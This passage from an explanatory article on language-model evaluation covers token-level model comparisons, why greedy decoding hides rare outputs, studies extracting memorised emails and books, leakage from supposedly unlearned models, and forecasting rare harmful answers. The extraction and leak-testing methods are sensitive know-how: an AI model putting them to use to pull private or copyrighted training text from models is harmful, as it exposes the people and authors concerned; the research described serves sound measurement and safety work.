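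Tjuatja and Neubig combined the two models' probabilities for each word with a numerical description of the word's context. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents each item as a combination of a few features, and collected the words on which each feature was most active. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe what the words in each group had in common, then checked the descriptions.

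They initially kept a group if the two models' probabilities differed by a median of more than 0.1, or their log-probabilities by more than 1. Some groups met only one of these criteria. For verbs describing physical movement, OLMo 2 13B's median advantage over the 7B version was only 0.046 in probability but 2.77 in log-probability, a probability ratio of about 16. For tabs between lines of dialogue, Llama 2 7B's median advantage over OLMo 2 7B was 0.22 in probability but only 0.25 in log-probability.

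Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B had almost the same perplexity per word, 9.86 and 9.80, yet the method found about 45 groups on which they differed. It found only 13 such groups between Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, whose perplexities were more than a point apart. The count of 45 overstates how varied the differences are, because many of the groups involve tabs and quotation marks in slightly different contexts. Other differences were more distinctive, such as those between the 13-billion-parameter models, which were also nearly tied. Llama was better at predicting the old spelling "to-morrow", and OLMo was better at predicting HTML line breaks.

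A model with clearly worse perplexity can also be better at predicting many kinds of tokens. The chat version of Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 13.9, compared with 9.9 for the base model, but it did better on 17 of the 26 groups of tokens on which the two models differed. These 17 included exclamation marks after emotional statements and the "were" in phrases such as "if you were".

Tjuatja and Neubig then tested whether such differences appear in text the models write. They generated 500 passages each from Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B and compared how often eight strings appeared. Six of the eight predictions held at the usual 5% significance level. Only the three for tabs, "https" and commas would remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests. "Morrow" appeared in none of the passages, but in a set of 5,000 per model it appeared 20 times in Llama's text and never in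 OLMo's.

The method is better for suggesting differences than for measuring them. Tjuatja and Neubig selected the groups and measured the gaps on the same text, so the gaps would probably be smaller on new text. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also produced partly different groups. A group that matters to a decision therefore needs to be tested on text that was not used to find it.

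## Measuring behaviours that the most likely output does not show

A test can miss a behaviour because it covers too few outputs, as Tjuatja and Neubig's smaller test missed "morrow". Greedy decoding is an extreme case because it gives the same single output for a prompt every time the test is run.

Suppose a chatbot reveals a password in 2% of its sampled replies to a certain prompt and refuses in the rest. Greedy decoding will most likely produce a refusal, so the password looks safe. But someone who samples 100 replies has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. If a behaviour has probability $p$ per sample, its chance of appearing in $n$ independent samples is

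$$P(\text{at least once}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

and the number of samples needed for it to appear with probability $c$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Probability per sample | Chance of appearing in 100 samples | Chance in 10,000 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 0.02 | 87% | almost 100% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | almost 100% | 2,995 |
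| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 1% | about 3 million |

Estimating the probability of a behaviour takes many more samples than observing the behaviour once. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a probability of 0.001 requires about 100,000 samples. That many samples would contain about 100 occurrences, which gives a standard error of about a tenth of the true probability.

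If the output of interest is one known string, sampling is unnecessary because the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities is its exact log-probability.

### Greedy decoding can err in both directions

Greedy decoding reproduces a passage only if every token in it ranks first. The chance of sampling the passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, whatever their ranks.

| Passage | Greedy decoding | Chance of sampling it |
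|---|---|---|
| 49 tokens with probability 0.99, and one second-ranked token with 0.4 | Fails | 24% |
| 50 top-ranked tokens, each with probability 0.6 | Succeeds | 0.0000000008% |

In a greedy test, the model would appear unable to produce the first passage, although it does so about one time in four when sampled. In the same test, it would produce the second passage, which sampling would yield about once in 120 billion tries. This happens because rank always ignores the margins between token probabilities, and those margins multiply over a long passage.

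### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce some of their training text, which may expose private information or infringe copyright. In the usual test, a researcher gives the model 50 tokens from a training document, decodes greedily and checks whether the model's next 50 tokens match the document exactly.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) gives a real example similar to the first invented passage. For one training document, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at 49 of the 50 positions and second at the other. Greedy decoding produced the wrong token at that position and never returned to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step reproduced the passage 16.2% of the time.

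Hayes and colleagues then tested 10,000 emails from the Enron dataset, which was part of the models' training text. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling extracted up to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The researchers conclude that greedy tests underestimate extraction more for larger models. The gap does grow in percentage points, from 7.7 to 13.0, but the ratio of the sampling rate to the greedy rate falls from 7.0 to 5.2.

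The maximum counts an email no matter how many samples it would take to produce it, so it is a poor estimate of what someone with a limited number of tries could extract. With few tries, greedy decoding can overestimate the risk. When Hayes and colleagues counted only emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needed about 17 samples per email to reach the greedy rate, and about 169 when they required a 99.9% chance.

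Switching from greedy decoding to sampling can also change which model looks less likely to leak training data. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same dataset. With sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries and every required chance of success.

The same measure can show how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Every ten characters through each book, they took 50 tokens as a prompt and computed the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a high bar, because 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of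 only about 0.5%.

The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, fell within passages above each of three higher thresholds.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
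| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* if a passage may take 100 tries on average, but less than half of it if a passage may take only two. These figures are somewhat generous, because a character counts as reproduced if any one of the overlapping passages containing it is above the probability threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the dataset. Averages over many books would have hidden this result, because most models had not memorised most of the books.

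As in other tests that use long strings, exact matching misses copies with trivial differences. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact text 14.3% of the time. Also counting two near-identical versions raised the total to 35.8%. In a 2026 study, Cooper and colleagues found that allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B. They avoided most of the computation that sampling requires by using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. The total probability of the matches it finds is a lower bound on the true value, and finding them takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

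### Memorised or merely predictable

If a very low probability can count as extraction, a model might seem to have memorised text that is merely easy to predict. Hayes and colleagues checked this by running the same test on emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen. After 500,000 samples each, 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. The two sets came from different sources, so differences between the emails may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough that memorisation is probably the main cause.

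The length of the passage matters because a model can predict a short one without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, had OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages for ten tokens with greedy decoding. It reproduced 7.54% of the continuations from its training text and reproduced unseen ones about 24% as often, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

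The opposite problem arises with 50-token passages from books. Unseen text had such a low probability under Llama 3.1 70B that a passage needed a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, to stand out from it. A probability of 10⁻²⁰ can therefore be good evidence that the model memorised a passage, even though sampling would practically never produce it. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage extractable only if its probability is higher than the text's predictability would explain and the model is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of tries.

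### Models that seem to have forgotten

Developers sometimes use *unlearning* to remove particular information, such as personal data or copyrighted text, from a trained model. Researchers have mostly tested it with greedy decoding.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 altered to forget Harry Potter. The unlearning appeared to work when the model answered questions about the books with greedy decoding, but sampled answers sometimes contained the right keyword. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence bound on the probability of such a leak was above 10%.

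The upper bound, however, depends heavily on the number of samples. If none of 28 samples leaks, the 95% upper bound is still just over 10%, while if none of 1,024 leaks, it is 0.3%. Because the bound stays high until there is enough evidence, it is a sensible basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it is less useful for estimating how much the model actually leaks.

Greedy decoding sometimes gives the right average score but doesn't show the variation around it. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, Scholten and colleagues found that the greedy score matched the average score of sampled answers for two unlearning methods. But the sampled answers varied considerably, so some revealed much more than the average.

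In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leakage grows with repeated sampling. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, this is the chance that at least one of the $k$ leaks, averaged over questions. They generated 200 answers per question and averaged the highest score over every possible set of $k$ answers, which is less noisy than drawing $k$ answers once.

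The table shows results on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. NPO, BLUR-NPO, LoUK and RULE are unlearning methods, and Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
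| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO with one sample but more often with 128, so which method is better depends on how many samples someone can draw.

The last row complicates the claim that these models have not really forgotten. The retrained model never saw the authors it was asked about, so it had nothing to leak. It still reached 62.2% with 128 samples, presumably because some answers are easy to guess and the automatic scorer sometimes accepts a wrong one. In another test, a model retrained without the article was asked which new bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland, and it also gave the right number, 669, in at least one of 64 tries.

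The excess over the retrained model is better evidence of remaining knowledge than the leak rate. For NPO, this excess grows from 3.7 points with one sample to 12.3 with 128, so repeated sampling reveals more, but far less than the leak rate's rise from 20.6% to 74.5% suggests. RULE scores far below the retrained model, probably because it trains the model against its own leaking answers. It seems to suppress the right answer instead of making the model match one never trained on the data, which may be enough if the goal is to keep the information secret.

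Sampling settings also affect how much leakage is measured. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with more samples when top-p was 0.2, even at a temperature of 1. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least the chosen value. At 0.2, that set is just the top token whenever its probability is at least 0.2, so sampling is nearly greedy.

The table also shows why the sampling formula has to be applied to each question before averaging. If every question had NPO's average leak probability of 20.6%, eight samples would produce a leak on 84% of them. The measured figure is 47.6%, because some questions produce leaks often and others hardly ever.

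### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use such small tests to predict unwanted behaviour at the larger scale. They measured the probability of the behaviour for each test prompt, even if it never occurred, and extrapolated from the highest probabilities.

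They found that the negative logarithm of the behaviour's highest probability on any prompt tends to fall as a power law in the number of prompts, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by about the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size and should do so again with each further tenfold increase, which gives a forecast of 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻³·⁴, or about 1 in 2,400, for 100,000. A developer who only checked whether the behaviour occurred would probably not have seen it in either test.

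Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, mostly by computing the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings.

The average forecast error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

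A specific answer is only a stand-in for harmful answers in general, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that searched sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for keywords. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. But none of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later prompts whose results were being forecast. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt. Each forecast also relies on a line fitted to just the ten highest values, so a few unusual prompts can change it. The method is promising for estimating the effect of scale alone, but nobody has checked it on billions of prompts.

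A behaviour can also be rare because few prompts trigger it, even when the model always decodes greedily. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods for estimating how often a given token would rank first on random prompts, using models of one to four layers. The true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no cases.

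The best approach was *importance sampling*, which draws prompts from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If the event occurs in a tenth of the altered draws, and each prompt that triggers it is 100,000 times as likely there as in the original distribution, its rate under the original distribution is 0.1 / 100,000, or one in a million. Extrapolating from the logits of ordinary samples was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. The tests used tiny models and artificial prompts, and importance sampling works only if it finds prompts that trigger the behaviour.

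Finding examples of a rare behaviour is hard too. *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests ways of generating typical transcripts that show a given behaviour. In its tests, no earlier training method beat the simple approach of sampling until the behaviour appears and then fine-tuning the model on those samples. That approach needs real examples, so it can't help with a behaviour too rare to sample even once.

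### When a tiny probability matters

A probability of 1 in 1,000 may be too low to matter in practice. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues accept that the risk may be limited if it takes thousands of prompts to reproduce a work even once. They also point out that if a million people entered the opening of a passage memorised with that probability, about 1,000 would get the exact continuation.

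The arithmetic is right, but it requires a million people to enter that particular text, which is much less likely than a million people using the model. The expected number of occurrences is

$$\text{total queries} \times \text{share of queries that use the prompt} \times p$$

Suppose a service handles a billion queries a day and one in ten million uses the relevant prompt. With $p$ at 0.001, the passage will appear about once every ten days. That rate may be acceptable if the passage is a paragraph from a novel, but not if it comes from someone's medical records.

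Someone who controls the decoding may not need a thousand tries. Cooper and colleagues note that beam search can often retrieve a nearly exact copy of such a passage in one attempt. They also used it to generate a near-perfect copy of all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from only "Mr. and Mrs. D". But sampling a secret once in 100 tries is useful only to someone who can recognise it. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can check a phone number or credit card number by other means, which isn't true of every secret.

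How easily text can be extracted may also matter in law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. If they are right, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would probably be poor evidence of a legal copy, although it would be good scientific evidence of memorisation.

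The right measure therefore depends on how people will use the model. The last column shows each measure applied to the chatbot that reveals a password in 2% of its replies.

| Expected use | Suitable measure | Result for the password |
|---|---|---|
| Software that always decodes greedily | The greedy output on the prompts it will receive | Refusal |
| One sampled reply | Probability per sample | 2% |
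| One person making 100 attempts | $1-(1-p)^{n}$ for each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 87% |
| 10,000 people asking once each | Expected number of occurrences | 200 leaks |
| Unlimited access to a downloaded model | Log-probability of the secret, compared with similar strings the model never saw | Depends on how easy the password is to guess |

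## What a report of a per-token measurement should state

Whether the chatbot with the password passes a test depends on how the evaluators decode, what they count and how many attempts they allow. A reader can interpret the result only if the evaluators state all three.

### What existing standards ask for

In late 2025, *EvalCards* argued that evaluation reporting standards had not kept pace. Several such standards have appeared since mid-2025, and their guidance on metrics is mostly to disclose which one was used rather than to use a particular one.

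*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for company reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report should give the number of test items, the scoring method, summary statistics such as the mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. For full credit, it must also state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether the evaluators set them before or after running the test.

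*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators document both the metric and the method of aggregation, because the average over several attempts and the best of them measure different things. It also recommends recording the settings they tried and discarded. It does not cover how to interpret the results.

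The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to consider reporting item-level results as well as aggregates. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report how results vary between runs, since two models with the same accuracy may differ in whether they fail on the same tasks every time.

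*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) has the most specific list of what to report about metrics, including the averaging rule, a 95% interval with its method and resampling unit, a proper scoring rule for probabilities, and a file of predictions that others can use to recompute the results.

These checklists are for evaluations in general and have no items for foils or answer tokens, so advice on those comes from interpretability research. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a table with a column for every metric and a row for every patching experiment. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to report the worst case as well as the average.

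### A proposed standard

The table combines this advice with some additions. An item marked "new" is a proposal.

| What to state | Reason | Who already recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| The question | In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small nearly always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but gave it a mean probability of only 49% | International Network |
| The exact answer strings, the foil and the tokeniser | In *Mind the Gap*, from 2025, one leading space changed a model's HellaSwag accuracy by more than 11 points | New |
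| The scoring rule, including the candidates and decoding settings | Janeiro and colleagues' English model scored anywhere from 61% to 72% on the same questions in 2026, depending on the likelihood rule | McCaslin and colleagues |
| One measure roughly linear in the logits | The same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 point or by 40 | Heimersheim and Nanda |
| The log-probability of the correct answer | A model can strongly prefer the answer to the foil and still almost never write it | Heimersheim and Nanda, for patching; new for other uses |
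| The foil's log-probability, separately | A logit difference can rise only because the foil became less likely | Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Accuracy of generated text, if the claim concerns behaviour | In 2024, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B's first-token and written answers differed on half of the MMLU questions | New |
| The order of averaging | In 2024, a circuit's score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues averaged ratios instead of dividing averages | Miller and colleagues; *Performance metrics in machine learning* |
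| The number of items, and the uncertainty | A model that gets 0 out of 100 may have a true accuracy of 3% | McCaslin and colleagues; International Network |
| The spread across items | A good average can hide complete failures | Miller and colleagues |
| The numerical precision of the model and of the calculation | In 2026, Yang and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic understated one average KL divergence by 19% | International Network, for the model; new for the calculation |
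| Every metric tried, and any that disagreed | In 2023, Zhang and Nanda got a ratio of 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference from the same experiment | New; the International Network asks for discarded settings |

The linear measure can be the logit difference or, without a natural foil, the log-odds or the margin over the strongest rival.

A report should state what its intervals cover. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the second are wider, so two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider population.

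Treating prompts built from the same template as independent can make the standard error too small. Suppose a test has 400 prompts from 20 templates, and all the prompts from the same template give the same result. The test then contains only 20 independent results, and the true standard error is about 4.5 times the one calculated from 400 independent results. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts corrects for this.

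### Fixing the main metric in advance

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends choosing one primary metric tied to the main claim before running the experiment. It also recommends choosing a few secondary metrics and reporting them whether or not the results are flattering.

A plan for a per-token measurement should state the formula, the answer strings, the foils, the rule for excluding prompts and the smallest difference that would matter. If it only names a metric, such as "logit difference", the researcher can still change the foil, drop awkward prompts or average in a different order. If there is real doubt about which answers to accept, the plan can include two scoring rules. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered one way of reading a model's answers as its main scoring rule and reported a stricter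 reading beside it.

Writing the conclusions beforehand also helps. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' statements about themselves, used one set of data for development and another for a single final test. Before scoring the final set, the researchers wrote down each claim's direction, the expected range of the result and the text they would use if the claim failed. Nine of the thirteen outcomes were exactly as specified. Without the written ranges, the researchers could easily have presented some of the other four as successes.

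A registered plan can turn out to be wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) handles this by leaving the original file unchanged, issuing a new version and flagging the deviation in any results published under the new version. Researchers may also have seen some data before registering. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) discloses two trial comparisons whose results its researchers already knew, including one in which 74 of 1,170 answers flipped.

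Prior knowledge is a serious problem for per-token work because anyone can run an open model, compute every metric in an afternoon, and only then preregister the best one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a good remedy. It tested 14 existing models, registered its settings and rules in March 2026, and then applied them to six models released later, the first of which was the confirmatory test. This method requires waiting for new models, and it can't settle a question about a particular existing model. For that, new prompts are the next best option.

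In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues answer the common objections that registration adds work and restricts exploration. They say the extra planning comes before expensive data collection, when it can still prevent mistakes, and researchers remain free to explore as long as they label the exploration. They accept that the protocol is a poor fit for very short deadlines and purely exploratory work. A first search for important attention heads is exploratory, so it makes sense to look at many metrics there and choose one in advance only for the follow-up test.

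### Wording a result that depends on the metric

The simplest safeguard is to use a verb that matches the measurement. A report can say that a model with a higher logit difference "favours the right answer over the foil more strongly" and that one with higher greedy accuracy "writes the right answer more often". The claim that a model "knows more" needs support from both measurements, and probably from other prompts.

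Metrics disagree only if they give clear results in opposite directions. If accuracy rises by 5 points with an interval of 2 to 8, and the logit difference changes by −0.1 with an interval of −0.6 to 0.4, the second result is inconclusive. The report should state that accuracy improved and that the effect on the logit difference is uncertain.

Agreement between metrics can also be weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them may measure the same quantity under different names. For example, the share of answers at rank 1 is the same as whole-vocabulary accuracy, so the two should count as one metric in a claim that a finding "holds across four metrics".

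When metrics conflict, the report should judge the registered claim by the main metric and state the conflicting result in the same sentence or the next one, because people who read only the abstract won't see a qualification in an appendix.

### A filled-in example

Suppose researchers compare two invented models, F and G, on recalling which country a capital belongs to.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
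| Question | Which model more often names the right country with greedy decoding? |
| Answer, foil, tokeniser | For "Nairobi is the capital of", the answer is " Kenya" and the foil is " Uganda". Every answer and foil is one token in the tokeniser that both models use. The foil is a country in the same region, chosen before testing |
| Scoring rule | The first generated token must be the right country. All tokens in the vocabulary are candidates |
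| Main metric | Greedy accuracy, registered before testing |
| Order of averaging | Each measure for each prompt, then the mean over prompts |
| Items and uncertainty | 100 countries with one prompt each and no exclusions. 95% intervals from the paired differences between models, for similar prompts in general |
| Numerical precision | Both models in bfloat16. Softmax in 32-bit arithmetic from the saved logits |
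| Metrics tried | The five in the results table, and no others |

Each model has only two patterns of probabilities, which keeps the arithmetic short. The most likely token is always either the right country or the foil.

| Number of prompts | F, right country | F, foil | G, right country | G, foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
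| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

This table also shows the spread across items. F is right on the 60 prompts in the first two rows, and G is right on the 80 in the first and third. The differences below use unrounded values.

| Measure | F | G | F minus G | 95% interval | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy accuracy (main) | 60% | 80% | −20 points | −32 to −8 | **G** |
| Mean probability of the right country | 0.62 | 0.42 | +0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 | **F** |
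| Mean log-probability of the right country | −0.71 | −1.02 | +0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 | **F** |
| Mean log-probability of the foil | −2.38 | −1.21 | −1.17 | −1.44 to −0.90 | **F** |
| Mean logit difference | 1.67 | 0.20 | +1.48 | 1.04 to 1.92 | **F** |

The two models differ by 20 points on both accuracy and probability, but in opposite directions, and neither interval includes zero. Someone who chose the metric after seeing this table could have declared either model the clear winner.

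The two metrics disagree because F puts nearly all the probability on the correct answer when it is right, while G is right more often but gives the correct answer only half the probability. Lowering the temperature would not change any greedy answer, but it would move each model's mean probability towards its greedy accuracy, so at a low enough temperature G would lead on both metrics. Someone sampling at temperature 1 would still get correct answers more often from F, but part of F's lead reflects its confidence rather than how many capitals it gets right.

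The researchers could word their conclusion like this:

> With greedy decoding, G named the right country for 80 of 100 capitals and F for 60 (difference 20 points, 95% interval 8 to 32). F gave the right country a higher mean probability (0.62, against 0.42 for G), so F would be right more often if we sampled one token at temperature 1. We do not conclude that either model knows more capitals.

### When log-probabilities are missing

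Many evaluators can't report every item in the standard because they reach the model through a company's interface. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, its log-probability tasks need a completions interface, not a chat interface, that supports the "logprobs" and "echo" settings. With "echo", the interface returns the text the evaluator supplied, so the program can read the log-probabilities of a chosen answer as well as those of the model's own output.

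Some interfaces return only the most likely tokens, such as the top 20. If the answer and the foil are both on the list, their logit difference can be computed exactly. If only the answer is missing, its probability is at most that of the last token listed, which sets an upper limit on the logit difference. For example, if the 20th token has a probability of 0.004 and the foil has 0.30, the logit difference is at most ln(0.004 / 0.30), or −4.3. The evaluator should report the limit and the number of prompts affected. Dropping those prompts would remove the model's worst failures and overstate its performance.

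If the interface returns no log-probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate probabilities by sampling. Estimating a mean probability takes fairly few calls. One sample for each of the 100 capitals would estimate F's mean of 0.62 with a sampling standard error of about 3.4 points, and ten samples each would reduce that to 1.1. Estimating the probability for each prompt takes far more calls. At a probability of 0.5, a standard error of 5 points requires 100 samples per prompt, or 10,000 calls for the whole test.

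Mean log-probability is even harder to estimate from samples. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, in which case its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is undefined. Adding a small constant to the estimate avoids this, but the constant then largely determines the score on the hardest prompts. It is better to report accuracy and mean probability and mark the log-probability as unavailable.

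When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so a single log-probability describes only one attempt. Evaluators need several attempts even with full access. The International Network also warns that output can vary at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests, and that providers may serve the same model at different precisions. The entry on numerical precision should therefore include the provider and the date of the test.

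### Whether more metrics make selective reporting easier

A standard that asks for several metrics gives researchers more numbers to choose from. If five independent metrics each had a 5% chance of showing a false difference, at least one would do so 23% of the time. Metrics computed from the same logits are correlated, so the true figure is usually lower, but the risk remains. Carro and colleagues list choosing the most flattering metric among the ways developers can make a system look better than it is.

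A researcher can compute five metrics and publish one, so reporting a single metric doesn't remove this risk. Fixing the main metric in advance reduces the temptation to report selectively, and listing all the others makes it easier to notice. The strongest protection is to publish the log-probabilities of the answer, the foil and the top token for every prompt, which is 300 numbers for 100 prompts. With these and the generated text, a reader can recompute every row of the results table for F and G and check whether the main conclusion depends on the metric.
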